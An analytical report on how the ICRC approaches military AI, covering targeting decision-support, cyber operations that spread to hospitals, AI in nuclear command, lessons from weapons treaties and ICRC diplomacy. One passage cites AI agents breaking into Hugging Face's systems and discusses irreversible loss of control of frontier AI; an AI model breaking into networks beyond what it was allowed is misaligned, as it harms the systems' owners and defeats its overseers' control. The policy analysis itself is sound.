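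After an operation, armies should examine how reliable the output was, how users responded to it and what happened to civilians, and they should suspend a faulty system until they have fixed it. An army could also measure its reviewers' catch rate by putting proposals it knows are wrong into the queue during exercises. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by showing them images of weapons that are not really in the bags. The ICRC has not proposed such tests, but they would replace a guess at *c* with a figure that commanders could act on.

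Two recommendations set firmer legal limits. States must include the software in their legal reviews of weapons when it is part of a weapon or of how an army uses one. Armies must not feed the software's recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously, because that would remove human approval.

The recommendations also cover detention, because armies may use AI to help decide whom to hold and for how long. In the ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, Droege called the prospect of algorithms making these decisions "Kafkaesque". The ICRC wants the authorities to stay in direct contact with detainees, partly to notice problems early. A guard who talks to a prisoner may learn that he is ill or that the army has the wrong man.

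### The case for using these systems

The ICRC does not ask armies to give up decision-support systems, and the military reasons for them are serious. An army under rocket fire may have only minutes to find a launcher before the crew moves it, and people in the town under attack could die if the analysis is slow. Harper (2024), in *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?*, argues that because people can hold very little information in mind at once, an AI adviser that combined detailed battlefield data with the whole body of humanitarian law might allow better judgements of proportionality.

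Careful people without AI also make terrible mistakes. In August 2021 American forces followed an aid worker's car around Kabul for about eight hours, decided that he was preparing a bomb attack, and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. They had plenty of time, but they took each new observation as evidence for what they already believed. Software that detected children near the car, or suggested an innocent explanation for the driver's route, might have made them reconsider.

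The ICRC accepts that such help is possible. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack would harm. AI could also gather public information about where civilians are, help planners choose a weapon that does less damage around the target, or alert troops to a protective emblem. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, so the ICRC wants them to consider building tools specifically for this purpose. Conroy (2024), a panellist at that year's International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, similarly argued that new technology gives armed forces an "unprecedented ability" to control their use of force, but that they must invest in good interfaces and a constantly updated picture of civilian life.

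These are good reasons to expect some benefit, but they are not battlefield evidence of it. Harper and Conroy argue from what well-designed systems could do, and the ICRC writes only that they "may" reduce harm. A fair test would compare similar attacks with and without the software, and the armies hold the records to do this. The result would also depend on what an army wanted from its software. Harper expects better outcomes if armed forces define success as avoiding war and obeying the law, and greater risk if they define it simply as faster decisions. An army that used the time it saved to check targets more closely could well kill fewer civilians than one with no AI, but it could easily kill more if it used that time to attack more targets.

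### How a cyber attack reaches a hospital

Bombing the wrong house usually harms one place, but an error in a cyber operation can reach every computer that runs the same software, including computers the attacker didn't know existed.

A cyber attack usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out what machines and programs a network contains. The attacker then looks for a flaw, writes code to exploit it, and uses the access to steal data or shut something down. The ICRC's working paper *Preventing ICT threats to civilian populations in times of armed conflict* (July 2026) reports that some AI tools can now perform complex tasks at all these stages. It also reports that both state operators and civilian hackers are adopting these tools, including in wartime.

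An army's supply office and a hospital may well use the same operating system. Code written to disable the first will then work on the second, and if the code copies itself, it can reach the hospital without anyone choosing it as a target. In June 2017, malware that entered computers through Ukrainian accounting software spread around the world within hours and crippled the shipping company Maersk, among others. It used no AI and relied on a handful of fixed methods. An AI agent might try new methods when others failed, so it could enter networks that a simpler program could not, and its user would find it harder to predict where it would stop.

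AI also shortens the time defenders have. Once a software company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. A hospital that updates its computers every two weeks is fairly safe if attackers need a month to write code that exploits the flaw, but if an AI tool can write it in an afternoon, the hospital is exposed until its next update. Hospitals in countries at war may update even less often, because their engineers have fled or are busy keeping the generators running.

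Other harm spreads through physical connections, as when a power cut stops a town's water pumps. In recent conflicts, the ICRC has seen cyber operations cut power to hundreds of thousands of people and disrupt water supplies, transport, banking and food storage. In 2022 intruders also gained access to the ICRC's own data on missing people, detainees and children separated from their families. The ICRC does not attribute any of these incidents to AI. It says only that AI "may" increase the speed, scale and harm of such attacks.

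Part of that forecast concerns attacks by civilian hackers. Analysts have counted dozens of civilian hacker groups in wars between states since 2022, and many of their members do not know humanitarian law or ignore it. With an AI tool that lacks adequate safeguards, a volunteer who could once do little more than deface a website might be able to disable a water company. The ICRC says that states must take all appropriate measures to prevent hackers on their territory from violating humanitarian law and must stop any violations that occur.

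The law is also unsettled on operations that cause no physical damage. Scrambling a city's land registry, for example, damages no machine but may leave families unable to prove that they own their homes. In a July 2026 statement at the UN, the ICRC asked states to focus on the limits that humanitarian law places on this kind of harm. States already largely agree that they must respect and protect medical services, so the uncertainty matters most for other civilian services and for data.

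The military case for cyber operations is partly humanitarian, and the ICRC acknowledges that they can achieve a military aim without necessarily harming civilians. An army could, for example, disable an air-defence radar on a port's control tower through the radar's network instead of bombing it and endangering the people working below. AI could help such an operation avoid affecting unintended systems, and it can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. But defenders benefit only once every hospital and water company has installed the repair, because an attacker needs only one that has not.

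### How AI could contribute to a nuclear war

Armed forces already use AI close to nuclear decisions. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast amounts of data. The commander was describing analysis, and no nuclear state has announced that it will let a machine order a launch. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, fears that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if a person always gives the order.

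One risk is a false warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Modern AI would probably interpret the satellite images better than the software of 1983, but it has no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from, because there have been none. Its developers must use simulations and tests, and its behaviour in the first real crisis would be uncertain. An enemy might also corrupt the data or break into the system.

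A false warning is more dangerous when people trust the warning system too much, and even a highly accurate system can mislead them. Suppose, for illustration, that a system never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, while the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Over a million days, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. An officer who knew only that the system was right on 99.99% of days might assume that almost every alarm was real. If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to one in a thousand, about nine in ten alarms would be real. How much to trust an alarm therefore depends mostly on the chance of an attack that day, which nobody can measure and which frightened leaders may badly overestimate.

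The third danger is lack of time. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a leader might have only a few minutes of that to decide. AI could finish the analysis sooner and leave more time to think. But staff could also use the time saved to present possible counterstrikes earlier, in what Kimball describes as a "menu" devised by algorithms. Garcia warns that leaders could feel compelled to authorise a response before they fully understood what was happening.

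AI could also create a danger by working well, if it makes a government afraid of losing its nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on each side's confidence that some of its missiles would survive a surprise attack, usually because they are on submarines or mobile launchers that are hard to find. If AI helps an opponent track those missiles, a government may decide in a crisis to fire them before they are destroyed.

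### What the ICRC and the nuclear states have said

The ICRC's *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, written for a security forum in Beijing in 2023, described the suggestion that AI could direct decisions on nuclear use as "among the most worrying". In April 2025 the ICRC gave nuclear command as its example of a use that armies should exclude altogether, writing that AI decision-support systems "must never be incorporated into nuclear-weapon command-and-control systems". Staehelin repeated the concern in China that November.

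The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have made narrower promises, which Kimball has collected.

| State | Date | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| China, United States | November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
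| Russia | May 2026 | A decisive role for human involvement and judgement |
| United States | 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions |

Kimball's list contains no pledge by India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

The joint pledge by China and the United States covers only the final decision, so either country could keep it while AI produced the warning, assessed it and recommended a response. The Western statements also cover the information that reaches the president, because they include the word "informing". But an officer who glances at a screen before passing on its conclusion is arguably "involved", so these pledges would not rule out the rubber-stamping that the ICRC fears in ordinary targeting. None of them includes a way to check compliance.

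In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than the pledges. Its *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, and urged nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against. The other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, were not among the nine opponents, but none of them supported it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school.

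The vote seems odd because the Assembly's text approvingly quoted American, Chinese, French and British pledges. These governments probably objected to letting other states set rules for their command systems, which are among their closest secrets, and the vote does not show that they want machines to launch missiles.

The ICRC's rule is the strictest of all, and it may be too broad. Nuclear command networks carry messages and need protection against hackers, and an AI tool that spotted an intruder could make an accidental launch less likely. It is unclear whether that tool counts as decision support, and the ICRC has not defined where the command system begins. Kimball makes the more specific proposal that governments should keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and should not use AI to choose nuclear targets. The ICRC's caution seems right for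 warning and launch, because developers have no real attacks to learn from and one mistake could kill millions. The case for keeping AI out of network defence is much weaker.

### The closest link to extreme risk

The ICRC's work comes closest to extreme AI risk when it addresses nuclear command. A mistaken alarm, a tired officer and a ten-minute deadline could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even without an AI model that escapes its developers or has goals of its own. Relief workers could do little for the survivors. The subject is also well within the ICRC's mandate, because it concerns how states use a weapon in war. The organisation can draw on decades of work on nuclear weapons, and it does not have to predict how capable frontier models will become.

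The ICRC has nevertheless done little with its own rule. The ICRC's *Reshaping risk reduction* (2026), written for that year's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, warns that command networks are vulnerable to human error and cyberattack and that new technology makes this worse, but it never mentions AI. Several of the measures it supports would reduce the danger anyway. If states took their missiles off high alert, a false warning would no longer force a decision within minutes, and joint early-warning centres would let officers from rival countries compare an alarm with what the other side could see. In its statement to the conference, the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement also pointed to a joint appeal by 22 National Societies to their governments on reducing nuclear risk. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

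## What do earlier weapons treaties teach, and does the lesson carry over to AI?

Humanitarian organisations have helped bring about treaties against several weapons that armies already owned or were about to buy. The more recent treaties used a method called humanitarian disarmament, and the ICRC now uses much of it against autonomous weapons. The Strategic Foresight Group and its partners named the Red Cross and the landmine ban among the precedents for their proposed compact on extreme AI risks. Humanitarian disarmament works best on a weapon that is easy to recognise, causes injuries that doctors can record, and is one that armies can largely do without. Autonomous weapons only partly fit that description, and frontier AI hardly fits it.

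### The method in five steps

The campaign against anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s followed the method most completely:

1. Doctors and relief workers documented the injuries. ICRC field hospitals and human rights groups published figures on how many people mines had maimed, and where.
2. Campaigners changed the question. Officers had asked whether mines helped to hold a border, and campaigners asked what happened to the farmers who ploughed the land afterwards. (A 1996 ICRC study of 26 conflicts also found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome.)
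3. They stigmatised the weapon with photographs of amputees and published lists of the governments that opposed a ban.
4. Willing governments, led by Canada, formed a coalition and left the CCW and its consensus rule behind.
5. They concluded a treaty in 1997 without the main possessors. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations, and the United States took part but did not sign.

These treaties are also meant to remedy harm, according to *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, based on interviews with fourteen campaigners. Members of the mine treaty must clear contaminated land and help survivors, as well as give up the weapon.

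Adopting a weapons treaty without the states that hold most of the weapons is risky. It can succeed if the stigma later restrains those states too, or if the treaty's members hold enough of the weapons for their own disarmament to matter.

### Private citizens start a treaty

In June 1859 Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, arrived in an Italian village where more than 9,000 wounded soldiers had taken refuge after the battle of Solferino. Thousands lay unattended in the main church. In a book about what he had seen, he proposed volunteer relief societies and an international agreement to support their work.

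The ICRC's *From the battle of Solferino* (2004) recounts how quickly the idea became law. Dunant and four other men in Geneva first met as a committee in February 1863. That October they put a draft to a conference of government delegates and private individuals, but the conference could only pass resolutions. The Swiss government then invited states to a diplomatic conference, where delegates from 16 of them adopted the first Geneva Convention in August 1864.

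Private citizens could therefore get from a first meeting to a treaty in 18 months, but they asked very little of armies. An army that spared the enemy's ambulances gained protection for its own and gave up no weapon. All the later cases in this section involved larger demands.

### An appeal in the middle of a war

In February 1918, after nearly three years of gas warfare, the ICRC publicly asked the warring governments to sign an agreement against it. In the appeal, included in *World War I* (1918), the ICRC described an arms race in which a soldier whose enemy used gas had to use it too and would then try to outdo him, so each side would compete to invent the cruellest methods.

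The ICRC's leaders also worked in private, in a way that fits awkwardly with neutrality. In *The Chargé in Switzerland (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*, an American diplomat reported a confidential appeal from two of them to President Woodrow Wilson. They urged the Allies to accept at once, provided the other side did the same. They thought Germany and its partners would probably refuse, which would give the Allies "an immense moral victory".

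The Allies were more worried about being cheated. *The Minister in Switzerland (Stovall) to the Secretary of State* summarises the French draft of their reply, in which the French asked what guarantee the Allies would have that Germany would not break its word again. Hansard (1918) records a British member of parliament asking the minister Lord Robert Cecil to make sure the army kept using gas for as long as the enemy did. Cecil replied, "It is entirely a military question." According to the ICRC, Germany did not answer until September, and it blamed its opponents for inventing gas weapons.

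No agreement followed during the war. The ICRC believes its work contributed directly to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. But the protocol did not ban stockpiling, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate with the same weapons. European armies mostly refrained from using gas against one another in the Second World War, though fear of retaliation explains this at least as well as the law does. Italy had used gas a few years earlier in Ethiopia, which could not retaliate.

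The hardest question for any agreement between rivals is still the one the Allies raised in 1918, which was how each side could be sure the other would comply. An appeal to conscience would not answer that question for AI, just as it did not then.

### A ban before the weapon spread

Blinding lasers are the usual precedent for acting early. Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked in the ICRC's legal division, described the campaign in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people unlawful. A few interested states objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction.

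The ICRC held four expert meetings on blinding laser weapons between 1989 and 1991. Because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, one meeting compared battlefield injuries and studied what sudden blindness does to a person. The ICRC later condensed the findings into an eight-page brochure. Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, an injury readers could imagine even though hardly any of them had seen a victim of a laser weapon.

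Governments became less indifferent to blinding laser weapons in 1995, when the weapons were close to going on sale. At an arms fair, the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser with a leaflet advertising that it could injure an enemy soldier's eyes. A manufacturer was also about to supply the US Army with a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. In January the United States had been the only country to oppose any new protocol. Human Rights Watch then published a report on the American programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in favour of a ban. The US Defense Secretary announced his support on 1 September, and states adopted the protocol six weeks later.

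The ICRC had wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but states prohibited only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even if one of these blinds somebody by accident. The Pentagon called such uses "absolutely vital", while the weapon that armies gave up was of minor value.

The ban is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears, because the forecast behind it was based on well-understood medicine and negotiators could separate the bad use from the valuable ones in a single sentence.

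### What the landmine treaty achieved

The landmine treaty has the best record of measurable results. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which presents the campaign's annual monitoring report, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and 32 have cleared all known contamination from their territory. Of the 162 member states, 157 report holding no stocks.

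Casualties have fallen less steadily. The monitoring reports counted roughly 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The figure for 2025 was 6,929, which The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) describes as 10% more than in 2024. The count includes victims of other explosives left behind by war, so the treaty could not have prevented all of them even if every state had obeyed it. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a member, accounted for half of the 2025 casualties. But 39 of the 54 countries and areas with casualties were members, in part because old mines keep exploding long after a government stops laying new ones.

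The treaty also lost members for the first time. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. A withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the state is at war by then. All five states lie on or near Russia's border, and they cited the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The ICRC and many other organisations and governments expressed deep concern.

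Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, about a quarter of the number that all members have destroyed since the Mine Ban Treaty began. Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, and has since made and used new mines, including some dropped by drones. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful because the treaty does not allow suspension in wartime.

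### A nuclear ban without nuclear states

In April 2010 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, told diplomats in Geneva that the debate on nuclear weapons should start from their effects on human beings. The call for abolition spread beyond the ICRC in 2011 with a resolution that Harvard Law School (2022) credits to the IFRC, but which came from the Council of Delegates, where all three parts of the Movement sit. Conferences in 2013 and 2014 then found that relief would fail if nuclear weapons were used, and this finding became the core of the case for a ban.

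States without nuclear weapons adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. Members may not possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow them on their territory, according to the United Nations' *Second Meeting of State Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023). They must also help people harmed by past use and testing. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that the treaty had 75 members and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026. No nuclear-armed state has joined. The world still has more than 12,000 warheads, and the president of the General Assembly expects the number to grow.

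At the first Review Conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), members approved a voluntary mechanism to match communities affected by nuclear tests with donors who can offer money or technical help, according to PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari*. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that delegates also raised the risks of AI in nuclear command. However, the states whose command systems worried them were not members of the treaty.

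A humanitarian argument can therefore win over most governments without leading to the removal of any warheads. Spoljaric called the adoption of the treaty a historic step, and the treaty's supporters expect the stigma to work slowly. Some pension funds have already stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, which puts real pressure on nuclear-armed governments, but they can easily withstand it.

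### Do such treaties restrain states that need the weapon?

Supporters of humanitarian disarmament believe a ban changes behaviour even among states that reject it. About 35 states are outside the mine treaty, and Human Rights Watch names only four of them as recent users: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. Fifteen make mines or keep the option of making them. The United States never joined, but for years it limited its use of mines, which is hard to explain without the treaty.

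The American example has become less encouraging. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and the Trump administration reversed the limits in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes evidence that American forces may have scattered mines near populated areas of Iran in March 2026, though these were apparently anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover. Most states that abstain from mines are not at war, so their restraint proves little.

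Sceptics argue that these treaties bind only states that never needed the weapon. That is close to true of the nuclear ban but too strong for landmines, because governments do not stockpile tens of millions of weapons they consider useless. The withdrawals do support a milder version of the argument. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed remote, and left when it no longer did. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, points out, however, that Lebanon joined during a conflict.

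The Harvard guide suggests that campaigners also appeal to national security, since a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. This argument is weak in Finland because Russia has not joined the ban. A Finnish general can reply that the ban takes the weapon away from Finland while Russia keeps it.

The evidence suggests that a humanitarian ban reduces the use of a weapon whose value is doubtful, even among some states that have not joined it, but is fragile when a government fears for its survival. Researchers at PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, note growing concern that campaigning for such bans is losing momentum as wars become more frequent.

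### How autonomous weapons compare

| | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Explodes when a person approaches | Designed to blind permanently | Depends on who or what selects the target | Depends on disputed measures of ability |
| Victims | Thousands of amputees | Very few, but doctors could predict the injury | Wounds like those from other weapons | None yet from irreversible loss of control |
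| Value to owners | Modest, until an invasion seems likely | Low | High | Very high, and commercial as well as military |
| Checking compliance | Inspectors can count stocks | Sales are fairly visible | Software can change unseen | Copies are easy to hide, large data centres are not |

Autonomous weapons are hard to define, but the problem is manageable. Autonomy is a way of using a weapon, so a campaign against "killer robots" has no single object to ban. The laser negotiators faced a similar difficulty, because armies used lasers for many purposes, and they solved it by prohibiting one function. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also prohibit one function.

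Victims of autonomous weapons are harder to document than victims of mines. A surgeon can recognise a mine injury from the shattered foot, but a fragment from an autonomous drone looks the same as one from a drone steered by a soldier. Doctors can count the wounded but cannot tell which of them were injured by autonomous weapons, so campaigners must rely more on the moral objection to letting a machine process determine who dies. People can imagine that without having seen it, as they can imagine blindness.

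Military value is the most serious obstacle. Armies could give up blinding lasers without changing how they fought, and many officers came to accept that they could do without mines. Generals would be hard to persuade that they could do without drones that keep attacking after the enemy has jammed their radio link. If governments return to mines when they are frightened, they will probably find it even harder to give up a weapon that works better. They would give up less under a ban limited to weapons that target people, since armies could still use autonomous weapons against missiles, ships and tanks.

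The coalition has also moved more slowly. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for ten years, through two review conferences. It has since been through a third. Willing states could still write a treaty outside the CCW. It would probably restrain its members and make exports more embarrassing, but it would do little to protect a soldier whose enemy had not signed.

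### Why frontier AI is a harder case

A landmine has no civilian use, so campaigners could condemn the weapon itself. The same AI model might help one biologist design a vaccine and another design a pathogen. Few people would accept a stigma on the model, though they might well accept one on a particular use of it, or on a company that released a dangerous model without testing it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a precedent for regulating a technology with mostly peaceful uses. It prohibits toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes such as industry and medicine. Companies must declare their work with the most sensitive substances, and international inspectors visit private plants. The United States and Russia both joined, and by 2023 all members had destroyed their declared stocks. So general-purpose technology and private ownership don't rule out a treaty. But inspectors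 can identify a nerve agent from a sample, whereas nobody can yet establish everything a frontier model can do.

Stigma may even work better against privately owned AI companies than against a ministry of defence, which has no customers to lose. The companies depend on buyers, investors and employees who can leave.

The small number of host countries is a bigger problem for the analogy. Each country that joins the mine treaty benefits even if others stay out. Croatia finished clearing its land in March 2026, and its farmers are safer now whatever Russia does. But an AI catastrophe that began in an American or Chinese laboratory would also affect countries that had signed a treaty against it.

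Suppose five countries host frontier AI developers, and each country's developers have an independent 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe over some period (the figures are invented). The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one host joined a treaty that eliminated the risk from its developers, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If a hundred countries without such developers joined instead, it would stay at 9.6% unless they used their markets to put pressure on the hosts. A treaty without the main countries that have the weapon or technology was a reasonable gamble for mines, but would be close to worthless for AI.

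Documenting harm also fails, at least for irreversible loss of control, because it has no early victims whose injuries could persuade governments to act. Records of smaller failures are the nearest substitute. Like Norinco's sales leaflet, the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made a supposedly distant danger harder to dismiss. But the ICRC's doctors could explain exactly how a laser beam destroys a retina, and no one has a comparable explanation of how a break-in would lead to a global disaster.

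Humanitarian organisations can still change the question under debate, as they did with earlier weapons treaties. Governments tend to ask who will win the AI race, but these organisations can ask what would happen to ordinary people if the winner lost control of its AI. They could also help stigmatise specific uses of AI, above all its use in developing biological weapons, which nearly every government already condemns.

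### Arms control or aviation safety?

Two other models deal better with the problem of host countries. One is arms control between rivals, which does not depend on sympathy for victims. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles from 1972 because each feared the other's. Greminger (2026) relies on the same motive in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, arguing that a shared instinct for self-preservation may bring Washington and Beijing together, as it has brought other rivals together over the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation.

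The ozone example makes AI look somewhat easier to govern than it is, because manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with safer ones. Nobody has a harmless substitute that does the same work as a frontier model. Nuclear arms control is a closer comparison, but it depended on counting weapons. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and later agreements let inspectors visit bases. A government can copy a trained AI model onto a few drives and hide it. It would have more trouble hiding the data centre that trained the model, so limits on very large training runs might be partly verifiable.

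Agreements without verification have a poor record when violations are easy to hide. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and ran an enormous secret programme for years afterwards. Even verified agreements can lapse. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

Civil aviation resembles the AI industry more closely. Private companies in a handful of countries build most large airliners, and nearly every country buys them. Under a system that states created in 1944, a national authority certifies a new design before it carries passengers, and investigators publish the causes of accidents so that other airlines can avoid them. Importing countries can also act alone. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model two days before the United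 States did.

The same case exposes a weakness, because the American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing before the two crashes, which killed 346 people. AI regulators would be tempted to do the same, since the companies employ most of the people who understand the models. Aviation also became safe by learning from crashes that each killed a limited number of people. That method would work for hospital software that misreads scans or an AI agent that breaks into one company's network, but not for a disaster that nobody can reverse. The 1944 convention covers only civil aircraft, so a similar agreement on AI would probably leave out the systems that armies and intelligence agencies run for themselves.

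Aviation is still the better model to start with, because independent tests and accident reports would be useful even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong, and a country can introduce them without waiting for its rivals. But these measures would not restrain a government that believed a faster, less tested model would decide a war. That would take an arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing, and they would have to answer the question the Allies asked in 1918 about what guarantee each side would have that the other was keeping its word.

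## How do they work with diplomats, militaries and technology companies?

Rival governments that want guarantees from each other sometimes find it easier to talk through an intermediary with no stake in who wins. The ICRC has long played this role in wars. It discusses military AI privately with armed forces and publicly with diplomats, and it works with engineers on a way to mark hospitals' computers as protected. Private mediators have gone further than the ICRC on frontier AI by bringing employees of American AI companies together with Chinese experts in Geneva.

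### Why armies talk to the ICRC in private

After an attack that killed civilians, an ICRC delegate may collect witnesses' accounts, take them to the commander responsible and ask what went wrong. The commander can answer more freely than he would to a journalist, because he expects the ICRC not to share the conversation with the press or prosecutors. International courts protect this confidentiality. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 1999 that ICRC staff did not have to testify, and the International Criminal Court's rules give the organisation a similar privilege.

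The same method could give the ICRC information about military AI that hardly any outsiders have. If targeting software mistook a family's van for a rocket launcher, the army might let ICRC lawyers see the record of the strike, including what the software recommended and how long the officer took to approve it. The lawyers could ask for a longer review before approval and return months later to find out whether the army had introduced one. The army would probably refuse the same access to a researcher who intended to publish.

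The drawback of confidentiality is that the public may learn nothing. In 2007 the ICRC sent the US government a confidential report concluding that the treatment of 14 prisoners whom the CIA had held in secret amounted to torture. The public could read it only in 2009, after a journalist obtained a copy. In the case of the van, lawmakers deciding whether to pay for more of the software would not hear about the mistake. Neither would another army that had bought the same product, unless the ICRC included a general warning in its advice to all armies.

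Outsiders cannot judge whether confidential talks change anything, and a government can cite them as proof of good faith while it carries on as before. Confidentiality does not guarantee access either. After an explosion killed dozens of Ukrainian prisoners of war at Olenivka in July 2022, the ICRC asked to visit the survivors, but the Russian side did not let it in.

### What the ICRC can obtain from diplomats

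The ICRC has been an observer at the UN General Assembly since 1990, so it can attend meetings, speak and circulate papers, but not vote. In 2026 it timed its contributions to the diplomatic calendar. The ICRC records that one of its lawyers, Noa Schreuer, addressed the first substantial session of the UN's cyber forum in New York on 22 July. On 1 October the ICRC (2026) submitted a working paper to the Assembly's disarmament committee, where states negotiate their annual resolutions on weapons.

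ICRC working papers are most useful to small delegations. A diplomat who covers every disarmament subject alone may have no specialist in autonomous weapons, but can propose a clause that ICRC lawyers have already drafted. The clause then has a state's support, though other governments can still reject it.

Public appeals, including those the ICRC has made with the UN Secretary-General, can get a minister's attention when a legal paper has reached only the ministry's lawyers. On 12 November, four days before the review conference on autonomous weapons opened, Spoljaric called on states to make sure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines". Appeals become less effective if the ICRC makes them too often. On 2 December the whole Movement issued another, *Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement issues solemn appeal* (ICRC, 2026), which asked states to uphold the rules of war in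 general.

The ICRC also holds meetings where participants do not have to defend a national position. In Geneva on 15 June, it discussed with outside participants how to bring AI decision-support systems into line with humanitarian law, according to ICRC's *Law & Policy Newsletter* (2026). Since 2022, its Global Cyber Hub has run symposiums in Luxembourg, Nairobi, Geneva, Vienna and Beijing under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. An officer can therefore admit that soldiers trust a system too much without embarrassing his government. The ICRC learns how armies use the technology, though it cannot hold anyone to what they said.

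States sometimes co-host meetings, which gives the meetings more weight. Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched an initiative with the ICRC to strengthen respect for humanitarian law. Its conference in Jordan is scheduled for 7 December 2026, according to Libnanews' *La Croix-Rouge appelle à protéger les secours avant la conférence de Jordanie*. The founding states come from different political blocs, but they do not include the United States or Russia.

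### The ICRC in China

The ICRC has had a regional delegation in Beijing since 2005. It maintains a "strategic dialogue" with the Chinese authorities, military and police, and with universities and companies, according to *Symposium on the Responsible Use of Technology in Humanitarian Action*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). What the ICRC discusses with the military is confidential, but its appearances at Chinese conferences give some idea of its approach.

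An ICRC official spoke at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, in 2019 and returned in 2023 for a discussion of AI and international security. Writing before the second visit, the ICRC welcomed China's "people-centred approach" to AI and saw parallels between its own two-tier proposal on autonomous weapons and China's distinction between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems.

China's position resembles the ICRC's more in structure than in substance. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, China listed the features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. A weapon that targets people but has a working off switch would apparently fall outside that description, although the ICRC would ban it. Still, the shared structure gives negotiators a starting point, and a Chinese diplomat could move towards the ICRC's position by widening the category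 of unacceptable weapons, which China already accepts.

The ICRC has taken the same message to civilian audiences. In March 2025, at the Boao Forum, an annual business and policy conference on Hainan island, Staehelin said that killing should always be a human decision and should not pass to software "that is then cut loose". In the same interview, published by BSS as *Act of killing in war should not be AI decision* (2025), he praised China's technology and its mediation in the Middle East. The ICRC's vice-president, Gilles Carbonnier, also praised China's technological leadership at Boao a year later, in an interview republished by BCCCI (2026). In Wuzhen in November 2025, Staehelin said that China had become one of the ICRC's main purchasing centres and that the organisation was looking at Chinese AI products for its own work.

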